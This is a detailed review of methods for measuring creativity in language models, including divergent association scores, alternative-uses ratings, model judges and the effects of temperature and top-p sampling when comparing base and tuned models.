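Creativity researchers usually define creative ideas as both new and appropriate, and the DAT measures only the first. Nakajima and colleagues therefore devised a conditional version, in which the model receives a cue noun and must list ten nouns that differ from each other as much as possible while staying associated with the cue. For *unity*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave *fragmentation*, *diversity*, *harmony*, *coalition* and six others. Random nouns from a dictionary would also differ widely in meaning, but few would be associated with unity.

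Each list receives two scores, novelty and appropriateness. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score. Appropriateness is the average of 100 × (1 + cos(*c*, *w*)) over the first seven valid words, where *c* is the embedding of the cue and *w* is the embedding of the listed word. A word with a cosine of 0.3 to the cue scores 130, and an unrelated word scores about 100. The researchers used 539 cues and collected one list per cue from each model at each temperature.

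The researchers rank models by novelty, but only those whose lists are reliably more appropriate than lists of random nouns. All 15 models met this standard at every temperature. The smaller, faster models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally scored higher on novelty. The larger, more advanced ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically gave words closer to the cue, and no model family did best on both novelty and appropriateness.

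The ranking is less informative than the two scores behind it. Because every model passed the minimum, the ranking favours models whose words are only loosely connected to the cue. Whether that makes them more creative depends on how much appropriateness a reader would trade for novelty. For a human comparison, Nakajima and colleagues gave the test to 11 volunteers, who produced 99 usable lists for 70 cues. The smaller models came closer to the volunteers on novelty, and many of the larger ones kept to the cue more strictly than the volunteers did. But two people given the same cue often produced lists with quite different novelty scores, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

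The choice of embedding also affects the result. Sentence-BERT, GloVe and fastText embeddings ranked the models in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. The ranking from BERT, the model on which Sentence-BERT is based, did not correlate significantly with any of the others. The researchers suspect that BERT's embeddings mostly point in a few directions, which distorts the cosines between them.

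Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that larger models score lower on novelty because their size, instruction tuning and safety training may push them towards conservative, predictable answers. But all 15 of their models are tuned, including the small ones that did well on novelty, and the models also differ in architecture and training data. They recommend comparing base and tuned checkpoints under the same sampling settings to measure how much tuning changes the two scores.

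### Scores for a model and its own base

Hardly anyone has published such a comparison, even for the ordinary DAT. The five matched pairs that Schapiro and colleagues tested appear to be the only clear case. The other large studies compare different models with each other, with people or with random nouns:

| Study | Models given the DAT | Matched base and tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ding | Five tuned models in the main test | None reported |
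| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | Tuned models from commercial and open families | None |
| Nakajima and colleagues | 15 tuned models | None |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 35 models of very different sizes | None |
| *CreativityPrism* | 17 models from eight families | None in the main comparison |
| Schapiro and colleagues | 55 tuned models, plus a matched comparison | Five pairs |

In the Mistral 7B pair, the tuned version scored 4 points higher than its base. This gap is small. A list's score rises by the same amount if just one word lies 14 points farther from each of the other six (6 × 14 ÷ 21 = 4).

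The tuned version repeated the same few words across its lists, so its average is close to the score of a single typical list. Running the same prompt another forty times would make that average more precise but would reveal little more about the model's associations. A small change in wording might produce a different set of repeated words with a different score. For a model this repetitive, four lists from each of ten differently worded prompts would be more informative than forty lists from one prompt.

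The base version has the opposite problem, because its lists vary and its average is less certain. Chen and Ding chose their sample sizes so that a model's average would be accurate to within one point with 95% confidence. This requires more than 1.96² × *s*² lists, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, so a standard deviation of 3 requires 35 lists and one of 6 requires 139. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that lower-scoring models also tended to have more variable scores. Taking the same number of lists from both versions may therefore give a precise average for the tuned model but a quite uncertain one for the base model.

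The scores of other models cannot fill this gap. The 35 models tested by Zhuo and colleagues include three from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). These are probably base models, though the paper does not say so. They scored far below the rest, and were still 5.7 points below OpenAI's models after the researchers adjusted for size. But the Pythia models were the smallest in the study, where the largest model had 2.4 trillion parameters, and the study included no tuned versions of them. The researchers also scored all ten words instead of seven and did not check that every output was a meaningful word.

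The effect of model size is uncertain. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models scored higher but with diminishing gains, and they mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of several possible reasons. *CreativityPrism* combines the DAT with the alternative uses task and a Torrance-style test into one divergent-thinking score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.683, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B at 0.614. Because scores vary so much between models that differ in several ways at once, a large tuned model outscoring a small base model is very weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

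The shortage may be partly because weak base models cannot take the test. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed models through pretraining and found that the earliest checkpoints could hardly follow a prompt and rarely produced suitable words. The researchers replaced the DAT with a recall version in which the model must pick the three most different words from ten in the prompt. There are 120 possible sets, and an experimenter can measure the probability the model gives each one. In one example, the best choice was *female*, *chalk* and *vegetable*. The three models in the study instead favoured sets of words that were likely to appear together in the training text.

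This version would be fairer to a base model because it requires less skill at following instructions. It also removes the need to come up with words, since the prompt supplies every candidate. A model could recognise that *chalk* and *vegetable* are unrelated without having to generate either word itself.

### If the base model scores higher

Suppose a base model averages 84 on the DAT and its tuned version averages 80, with the same prompt and sampling settings and few discarded lists. The base model may connect more remote ideas, with tuning having narrowed the associations it uses, or it may have chosen rarer words. An experimenter can test the second explanation by comparing lists with similar average surprisal, or by rescoring both sets with Sentence-BERT. If the gap closes, word frequency accounted for most of it.

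The base model's answers may also have depended little on the instructions. The control prompt from the earlier studies is a good test of this. Suppose the base model scores 83 when asked for any ten nouns and 84 when asked for very different ones, while the tuned model goes from 70 to 80. The base model's words would then be scattered under either prompt, while the tuned model's usual list would be narrower but would widen considerably on request, which is closer to what people are asked to do in the DAT. Reporting only the 84 and the 80 would hide this difference.

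The conditional version is another check. Given the cue word *unity*, a base model with broader associations should produce words that are more varied but still related to it. If the model's novelty is high but its words are barely closer to the cue than random nouns are, the extra distance is probably noise.

Even if a base model's advantage survived all these checks, it would concern variety within a list, not across repeated lists. It also would not show that tuning had erased any associations. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just by asking them to choose words with varied etymology, and *CreativityNeuro* (2026) pursues the same goal by adjusting a model's weights. If a request like the one about etymology raised the tuned model's score to its base model's, tuning would more likely have changed the list the model gives by default than erased associations.

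## Alternative uses and Torrance-style scoring: how originality is judged

Researchers can score the DAT by measuring distances between nouns, but the alternative uses task produces phrases and sentences, so a person or a program has to judge how good each one is. Responses are usually rated on four scales from the Torrance tests: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. All four depend partly on habits that post-training can change, such as how many ideas a model lists before it stops and how fully it explains them. A tuned model can therefore score higher or lower than its base even if the range of its ideas hasn't changed.

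### One list of uses for a brick

Suppose someone taking the test writes six uses for a brick:

1. build a wall
2. doorstop
3. paperweight
4. bookend
5. grind it into red pigment for a cave painting
6. a step in a garden pond so that hedgehogs can climb out

Fluency is the number of relevant ideas. A scorer would normally exclude building a wall because that is a brick's ordinary purpose, leaving a fluency of 5.

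Flexibility is the variety of the ideas. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, define it as both the number of categories and the number of switches between them. The doorstop, paperweight and bookend all use the brick's weight, the pigment uses its material, and the step helps an animal, so the list covers three categories with two switches. Moving the pigment to just after the doorstop would add a third switch without adding a category.

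Elaboration is the amount of detail. A simple rule gives one point for each detail beyond the bare idea. The doorstop, paperweight and bookend score zero. The pigment scores two, for its colour and the cave painting, and the step scores two, for the pond and the hedgehogs. The total is 4, or 0.8 per use.

Originality is how unusual the ideas are. A rater using a scale from 1 to 5 might give the doorstop and paperweight 1 each, the bookend 2, the pigment 3 and the step 4, for an average of 2.2 and a total of 11. If the writer had listed only the pigment and the step, the average would rise to 3.5 while the total fell to 7. Longer lists therefore tend to raise a model's total but lower its average.

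### Three ways to rate originality

Traditionally, at least two people rate each answer without knowing who wrote it. In the method Domanti and colleagues describe, raters consider how uncommon an idea is in the sample, how far it is from what people usually think of, and how clever it is. The first criterion makes the score depend on which answers the raters see. If a tuned model gives the same clever use in forty lists, raters who see all forty should give it a lower score for being common, but raters who see only one list have no reason to.

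Training improves agreement between raters. The two raters in the data that Domanti and colleagues used had practised until they matched experts, and their reliability was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower in *LLM Discussion* (2024), where Lu, Chen and colleagues had 42 less practised people rate answers from GPT-3.5, a tuned model, on four creativity tests. They compared each person's ratings with the average of the others using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.51 for originality and 0.21 for flexibility. Without ties, a tau of 0.51 means the two orders match for about three pairs in four.

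The second method measures the semantic distance between the object and the answer. In an example from Domanti and colleagues, the object is a shovel and the answer is "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The cosine similarity is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63. This method compares each answer only with the object, whereas the DAT compares the words in a list with each other. Ten nearly identical versions of one remote use for a brick would all score well because each is far from *brick*. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.20 between semantic distance and human ratings, although the method does better when researchers average over all of a person's answers.

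The third method uses a language model as the judge. Some judges are models trained for the task. OCSAI, a version of GPT-3 trained on 27,217 AUT answers and their human ratings, has reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. CLAUS is a multilingual model trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Other judges are chatbots given the instructions for human raters. The ChatGPT judge that Lu and colleagues used had a tau of 0.52 with the average human rating of originality, about the same as an individual human rater. For elaboration, its tau was 0.28, compared with 0.48 for individual raters.

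These figures may not carry over to answers written by models. When Domanti and colleagues used OCSAI to score a mixture of answers from students and ChatGPT-4o, its correlation with the human raters was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for the students' answers alone. The correlation between OCSAI and a ChatGPT-4o judge also fell, from 0.61 on all the answers to 0.38 on ChatGPT-4o's alone. Agreement with people was weak partly because the human raters gave 94% of the answers a score of 2, which left few differences for any judge to match. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a judge validated on people's answers can rank a base model against its tuned version.

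### How many ideas, and how many kinds

A model can keep listing uses long after people taking the AUT run out of time or ideas. In the data Domanti and colleagues used, ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 43.8 uses for a shoe and a fork combined, while students gave 15.6. The students had three minutes per object and spoke their answers aloud, so the gap partly reflects how fast people can talk.

The wording of the prompt can change a model's fluency severalfold. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten differently worded prompts and 100 answers per prompt. No prompt specified a number of ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15 ideas when told it was the most creative person on the planet, and 76 when asked to think first about the bottle's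 physical features and where they might be useful. The study included no base models, so it does not compare base and instruction-tuned versions.

Haase and colleagues nevertheless calculate that prompts explain only 4% of the variance in fluency, while the choice of model explains 51% and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt explains 34%. This is consistent with the result for Claude, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas each and the other ten models all averaged fewer than 50, so differences between models outweigh the effect of the prompt in the total variance. The prompt could matter much more when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because experimenters often have to word it differently for the base model. A fivefold difference in fluency might then come entirely from the wording.

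The wording of the prompt also affects originality, often in the opposite direction from the number of ideas. The prompt about the most creative person raised Claude's average originality from 3.50 out of 5 with a plain instruction to 4.26, but reduced the number of ideas. Across models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality, 4.06, and gave only about 14 ideas per answer. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.81 over about 153 ideas, and Haase and colleagues think that giving so many ideas lowered its score. A fairer comparison would use the same number of ideas from each model, such as the first five.

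A length limit affects the base and tuned versions of a model differently. Within 512 tokens, a model that writes 12 tokens per use has room for 42 uses, while one that writes 60 tokens per use, including a title and an explanation, has room for eight. A tuned model that explains each use may therefore score lower on fluency. If the base version keeps writing until it reaches the limit, its fluency score mostly reflects the limit that the experimenter chose.

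Some researchers remove fluency from the comparison by fixing or matching the number of answers. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025), 24 people and 24 models had to give exactly three answers per item, and the prompts in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) ask for 100 uses. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), the experimenters paired each of 481 human lists of uses for a brick or a knife with a list of the same length from GPT-5-mini. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) drops fluency and elaboration as core measures for models, since experimenters can raise either by changing the settings or asking for more. For a base model, a small fixed number of answers is safer than 100, because a long list gives it more chances to drift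 into other text.

Flexibility is partly a by-product of fluency, since a list of twenty uses has more room for different categories than a list of five. Flexibility scores also depend heavily on who counts the categories. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the ChatGPT judge's counts for GPT-3.5 working alone on the AUT averaged 9.0 ideas in 8.8 categories, while human raters counted 8.1 ideas in 4.3 categories. When several copies of GPT-3.5 discussed the task, the judge's counts averaged 9.2 ideas in 9.7 categories. A list can hardly cover more categories than it has ideas, so the judge's counts were evidently inaccurate.

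Haase and colleagues used a more mechanical measure. They sorted ideas into ten themes by keyword, such as gardening or survival, and calculated the entropy of the themes:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of ideas in category *c*. In the brick list, the three categories have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so *H* is 0.95. If each of the five uses had its own category, *H* would be 1.61. Doubling the list in the same proportions leaves *H* unchanged, so *H* depends less on fluency than a count of categories does. The keywords are a weakness, because unusual ideas that contain none of them all go into one miscellaneous group.

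### When detail looks like originality

Tuned models often explain each use, while people tend to just name it. Domanti and colleagues tested whether this difference affects automatic originality scores. They reused the answers and human ratings from *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), in which 81 psychology students and ChatGPT-4o, in 81 separate chats, took the AUT in Italian. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o each rated the 4,813 valid answers twice, first in full and then shortened to the core idea. For example, a long answer about filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake became "portable Zen garden."

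The researchers split the students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The table gives average originality on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Text rated | ChatGPT-4o | Lower-scoring students | Higher-scoring students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
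| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

All three automatic raters scored ChatGPT-4o's full answers above those of even the higher-scoring students, while the human raters scored them below. A statistical model that allowed for differences between objects and, in most cases, between participants estimated ChatGPT-4o's lead at 0.17 points with OCSAI, 0.22 with CLAUS and 0.42 with ChatGPT-4o as the rater. When the automatic raters scored only the core ideas, ChatGPT-4o trailed by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.73 points, respectively. The OCSAI deficit narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

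The reversal is a little smaller than it seems, because the researchers split the students using the same kind of ratings they then compared, separately for each rater, which favors the higher-scoring half. The midpoint between the two halves roughly represents the average student. Measured against that midpoint, trimming reduced ChatGPT-4o's lead from 0.21 to 0.14 with OCSAI as the rater and from about 0.29 to nothing with CLAUS. With ChatGPT-4o as the rater, a lead of 0.77 became a deficit of 0.35. Detail therefore accounts for all of ChatGPT-4o's lead with two of the raters, but only about a third of it with OCSAI.

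Domanti and colleagues describe the preference for ChatGPT-4o's full answers as a self-preference bias in language models. That term fits ChatGPT-4o, which was rating its own answers, better than it fits CLAUS, which belongs to a different model family. CLAUS's preference disappeared when the extra detail was removed, so it was probably responding to length and style rather than to similarity between the models.

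Trimming can also remove real creativity. One of the higher-scoring students suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants to cross in an anthill. The idea loses most of its charm when it is cut down to "bridge". A lower score for a trimmed answer therefore doesn't prove that the rater had been rewarding empty words.

Results on how length affects human ratings are mixed. The two people in this study rated only the full answers, so the effect of trimming on their ratings is unknown. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) found that longer AUT ideas received lower originality ratings because the evaluators preferred concise ones. Lu and colleagues found that people favoured longer answers when rating elaboration. Asked how a donkey and a horse are alike, one model wrote a rambling passage about interstellar companions. People gave it an average of 3.88 for elaboration, while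 the ChatGPT judge gave it 1 because it barely addressed the question.

Length also matters when all the answers come from models, though less. Haase and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the length of an idea and its automatic originality score, so length could account for about 12% of the variance. After they adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B rose from sixth to third. They conclude that the best models do have more original ideas. However, their prompts asked every model for one-line ideas, which limited the differences in length. If a base model wrote "doorstop" and its tuned version wrote a paragraph about rustic home decor, the difference in length would be closer to that between the students and ChatGPT-4o.

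The easiest control is to limit length in advance. A prompt in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (2024) specifies five-word uses with no adjectives. A tuned model will follow such a rule more reliably than its base, so an experimenter may still have to trim the base model's answers by hand, ideally without knowing which version wrote them.

### Nonsense, and what judges like

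Semantic distance has the opposite weakness, because it can reward answers that make no sense. Suppose a base model suggests using a brick "to invoice the harbour's violins". If the embedding of that phrase has a cosine of 0.10 with *brick*, its distance is 0.90. If the hedgehog step has a cosine of 0.35, its distance is only 0.65, so the nonsensical answer scores higher. As with random nouns on the DAT, a model that stops following the task can gain points. This error favours whichever version produces more incoherent text, usually the base model.

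Rating sense or usefulness separately identifies most answers that are strange but useless. *CreativityNeuro* describes tests in which people rated uses for originality, surprise and utility, and *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports coherence alongside creativity. Averaging the two ratings would hide the problem, since a very strange but useless answer could get the same score as a dull but useful one. It is better to remove answers that are not possible uses, report how many there were, and rate the originality of the rest.

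Model judges are more likely to detect nonsense, but most are instruction-tuned, so they may favor the clear, complete and confident style that preference tuning rewards. This would put a base model at a disadvantage even when its ideas are just as original. The results with full and trimmed answers are consistent with such a bias, but they compare a tuned model with people rather than a base model with its tuned version.

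A study of advertising ideas shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the judge. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 marketing professionals to choose between pairs of ideas from 16 models, none of them described as a base model. Three judge models then compared the same 11,012 pairs, each judge using three sets of instructions. Their rankings correlated with the professionals' ranking at between 0.04 and 0.63, depending on the judge, its instructions and the type of idea.

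Bhat and colleagues also gave the models Torrance-style tasks. On questions about reusing or improving familiar things, GPT-4o as judge gave nearly every model close to 5 out of 5 for fluency and flexibility, so only originality separated them. The originality scores correlated at 0.33 with the professionals' ranking, which was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence against the scores, because the professionals saw little difference between the models. Their favourite model would beat their least favourite only about 61% of the time. Marketing ideas also have to suit a brand, unlike unusual uses for an inner tube.

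### An early benchmark with seven Torrance-style tasks

*Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first large benchmarks of this kind, which already had most of these problems. It adapted seven verbal tasks from the Torrance tests: finding unusual uses for objects, working out the consequences of strange events, imagining oneself in impossible situations, coping with a difficulty such as the loss of all books, solving everyday problems, improving a product, and writing imaginative stories. GPT-4 wrote 100 questions for each task, and people checked them.

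Six models answered all 700 questions with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on the four scales. All six models were chat versions and none was a base model, so the results compare different tuned models. These are the scores for unusual uses:

| Model | Originality | Elaboration | Flexibility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
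| Llama 2 13B Chat | 4.28 | 4.91 | 4.86 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.26 | 4.88 | 4.85 | 4.98 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.94 | 4.30 | 4.64 | 4.91 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 3.69 | 4.13 | 4.21 | 4.91 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.67 | 3.76 | 4.06 | 4.86 |

Across all seven tasks, GPT-3.5 scored highest, followed by the Llama 2 models, Vicuna and Qwen. The models generally did best on elaboration and worst on originality. Zhao and colleagues find the low originality unsurprising in systems that learned from human text. Model size made little difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter one on unusual uses, and the smaller Vicuna beat the larger.

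The fluency scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models. The six models rank in the same order on originality and elaboration, except that the top two are swapped. Better models may do better on both. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 had given higher originality scores to answers with more detail, and the benchmark didn't rule this out by also scoring trimmed versions of the answers.

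The benchmark includes two tuned versions of the same Llama 2 base models, Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 Chat. At 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 Chat scored 4.28 for originality on unusual uses and Vicuna scored 3.67. The gap of 0.61 reflects what their developers did after pretraining. Without a score for the base model, there is no way to tell whether one kind of tuning raised originality, the other lowered it, or both moved it in the same direction by different amounts.

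Some models also scored lower because they misunderstood questions. Vicuna and Qwen sometimes gave irrelevant answers or refused to answer, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a lack of creativity. A base model would probably lose many more points for the same reason, so its score would be a poor measure of its ideas.

The check against human judgment was weaker than it appears. Twenty people compared 84 pairs of answers and picked the more creative one or declared a tie. To calculate a correlation, the researchers converted these choices into scores using GPT-4's own scores. The preferred answer received the higher of GPT-4's two scores for the pair, and tied answers each received the average. The correlations were 0.50 (Kendall) and 0.56 (Spearman), but random choices would also have produced a positive correlation, because a pair that GPT-4 rated highly keeps its high scores whichever answer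 wins. The share of pairs on which people and GPT-4 chose the same winner would have been more informative.

### The missing scores for matched pairs

Published results on the AUT and the Torrance tests compare tuned models with people, with each other, or with themselves under different prompts. Recent preprints do not appear to include scores for both a base model and its tuned version. Psychology journals may contain such a comparison, but none of the large studies of model creativity cites one.

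*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* reports AUT scores for three sizes of Qwen3. Its "Base" column gives the results for the off-the-shelf models, which had already been post-trained, before the paper's extra training in word games. The extra training hardly changed the AUT results. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 3.37 to 3.35 for creativity and from 4.88 to 4.90 for coherence.

*CS4* (2024) compares the base version of OLMo with an SFT version and with that SFT version after further training on human preferences. Each model writes stories that must satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judges the stories. With 7 constraints, the preference-trained version did much better than the SFT version, but with 31 or more the two were nearly equal. The paper's explanation is that preference training helps a model choose among many acceptable stories, which is of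 little use when hardly any story satisfies the constraints. These results concern the quality of stories under constraints and don't show how many different ideas either version could produce.

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, came closest to filling the gap. They gave AUT prompts to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, its official tuned version and variants trained for creativity, for reasoning or to simulate human behaviour, and compared activity inside the models with brain scans of 170 people doing the same task. The base model's resemblance to the scans largely disappeared once it began to answer. They think the base model probably failed to follow the instructions. They also had Gemini 3 Flash score AUT answers to relate creativity to brain resemblance across models of different sizes, but they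 report no AUT score for the base model.

Their scoring prompt would suit a matched comparison well because it calls for only the most original idea, in a few words, so fluency is irrelevant and there is little room for elaboration. They drew four answers per prompt at the same sampling settings. Scoring the base model's answers too, after excluding those that are not uses, would directly test whether tuning changed originality in this pair. It would not measure flexibility, because each answer contains only one idea.

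## Temperature and other sampling settings

Using the same sampling settings for a base model and its tuned version does not guarantee a fair comparison. The settings act on the probabilities each model already has, so the same change can affect the two models very differently. A temperature that adds some variety to a tuned model's answers may turn its base model's answers into gibberish. The choice of settings can therefore widen, narrow or even reverse a gap in diversity.

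### What temperature changes and what it leaves alone

At each step, a model assigns a raw score *z*ᵢ to every token in its vocabulary. The program that generates the text divides the scores by the temperature *T* and converts them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so sampling becomes greedy decoding.

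Suppose a tuned model is choosing the first noun for a DAT list and, at a temperature of 1, gives *apple* a probability of 0.90, *violin* 0.08 and *glacier* 0.02. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. If the base model gives the same nouns 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, the tuned model is still more predictable at 2.

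The table extends the example. The effective number of options is e^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the three probabilities. This number is 3 when all three nouns are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain.

| Temperature | Base model | Effective options | Tuned model | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.5 |
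| 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 2.9 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 | 2.3 |

The base model at temperature 0.5 and the tuned model at temperature 2 have almost the same probabilities. An experimenter who lowered the base model's temperature to keep it on task and raised the tuned model's to make its answers more varied could wrongly conclude that tuning had no effect.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves them in the same order. But the ranking of whole answers can change, because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose an answer about a brick begins with *doorstop* with probability 0.4 and with *a* with probability 0.6, and ten equally likely uses can follow *a*. At a temperature of 1, *doorstop* is the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for each of the others. At 0.1, it falls to about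 0.02 and each of the others rises to about 0.10.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) provides evidence from 15 matched pairs of base and tuned models that tuning does more than sharpen a model's probabilities, which is all that lowering the temperature does. Ansari asked each model for a random whole number within a range and computed the exact probability of every number, which avoids sampling error. In every pair, the tuned model was further from giving all numbers an equal chance. It also had preferences that its base lacked. Excluding the ends of the range, base models gave multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share of probability, while tuned models gave them 0.12 times or less. Lowering a base model's temperature would not produce this avoidance of round numbers, because the base model hardly avoids them to begin with.

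*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares tuned models with base models run at reduced temperatures, down to 0.8. Tuning reduced entropy and made the models worse at predicting real text. The size of this effect varied with model size, whereas lowering the temperature had similar effects on small and large models. How the effect of tuning varied with model size differed between model families, so this evidence is weaker than Ansari's.

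### Why a higher temperature may not restore variety

The example with three nouns leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the tuned model splits 0.01% of its probability equally among 100,000 tokens that make no sense at this point. Their combined share grows to about 8% at a temperature of 1.5 and about 70% at 2. Real token probabilities are less even, which slows this growth, but nonsensical tokens still become more likely relative to sensible ones as the temperature rises.

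Longer answers are also more likely to contain errors. If one token in a hundred is wrong, a 30-token list of nouns has a 74% chance of containing no errors, while a 300-token story has a 5% chance. The temperature can therefore be higher for the DAT than for story writing.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, worked out when a higher temperature helps. They separate precision from recall, which a single diversity score can mix up. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, judged against a reference set such as stories written by people. Recall is the share of the reference set that the outputs cover. Random text can score well on many measures of diversity, but it has poor recall because it covers little of what people write.

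Their theory considers a model that gives some acceptable tokens too little probability at one point in the text and gives unacceptable tokens a little probability at another. A higher temperature helps correct the first flaw but worsens the second, and the same temperature applies at both points. When acceptable tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary, recall may rise at first as the temperature increases, but it eventually falls below its value at a temperature of 1.

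Verine and colleagues estimated that the tokens carrying 90% of the probability make up at most about 0.03% of the vocabulary in programming answers and 4% in stories. As temperature increased, recall on an artificial multiplication task rose and then fell to zero, while recall on story writing and programming problems improved little or not at all before falling. Changing the training worked better than raising the temperature. On stories, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with a method that favours coverage had a recall of 12.6%, against 8.9% with ordinary training, and almost the same precision. The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions.

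For such a comparison, the theory implies that the effect of a higher temperature depends on how likely unusual answers are, relative to nonsense, after tuning. If tuning has made "a step for hedgehogs" a less likely use for a brick but still much more likely than nonsense, a moderately higher temperature will bring it back. If tuning has made it about as unlikely as nonsense, a higher temperature will bring back both.

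### What top-p sampling cuts off

Top-p sampling is meant to remove the nonsense. After applying the temperature, the program keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose total probability reaches *p* and discards the rest. With *p* at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the tuned model in the example keeps *apple* and *violin*, which add up to 0.98, and discards *glacier*. With *p* at 0.90, it keeps only *apple* and produces it every time. The base model keeps all three nouns at either setting because its top two add up to only 0.80. The same cutoff can therefore turn a smaller difference in variety between the models into a large one.

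Sampling from the full vocabulary may hurt the base model more than the instruction-tuned one. *DiffSampling* (2025) uses the DAT to compare ways of choosing tokens, and notes that the task requires keeping a wide range of possible tokens while excluding unsuitable ones. Nearly any noun could come next in a list of unrelated nouns, so a cutoff may remove good choices along with the nonsense.

Verine and colleagues measured how top-p sampling affects story writing. At a temperature of 1, recall was 0.086 without a cutoff, 0.058 with *p* at 0.9 and 0.001 with *p* at 0.5. Precision was 0.848, 0.805 and 0.996, respectively. With *p* at 0.5, nearly every story was plausible, but the stories covered almost none of the range of the human-written ones.

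A mild top-p cutoff explains little of the narrowing in Ansari's random numbers. Ansari measured the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, a top-p of 0.95 typically increased this share by only 0.035 at a temperature of 1. Tuning had a far larger effect on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, raising the share from 0.135 in the base version to 0.966 in the tuned one. Most of the tuned version's concentration was present before any cutoff. When its answer had to begin with "Answer: ", it chose 17 with a probability of 1.000.

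### How much variety a higher temperature adds

Most experiments on temperature and creativity use only tuned models. They show how much a higher temperature can increase the variety of a tuned model's answers, but not whether it can make them as varied as the base model's.

Developers and researchers have often called temperature the "creativity parameter". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave the tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." and sampled 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. The embeddings of high-temperature stories largely overlapped with those of low-temperature ones. They then had 36 people rate a separate set of 31 stories on five-point scales. Novelty rose by about 0.3 points for each 1-point increase in temperature, and the stories became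 slightly harder to follow. Typicality and cohesion did not change significantly.

The model sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which kept its text readable but may have limited the effect of high temperatures. The study used one model, one prompt and 31 rated stories, so its result is better as evidence against a strong general claim than as a precise measure of temperature's effect.

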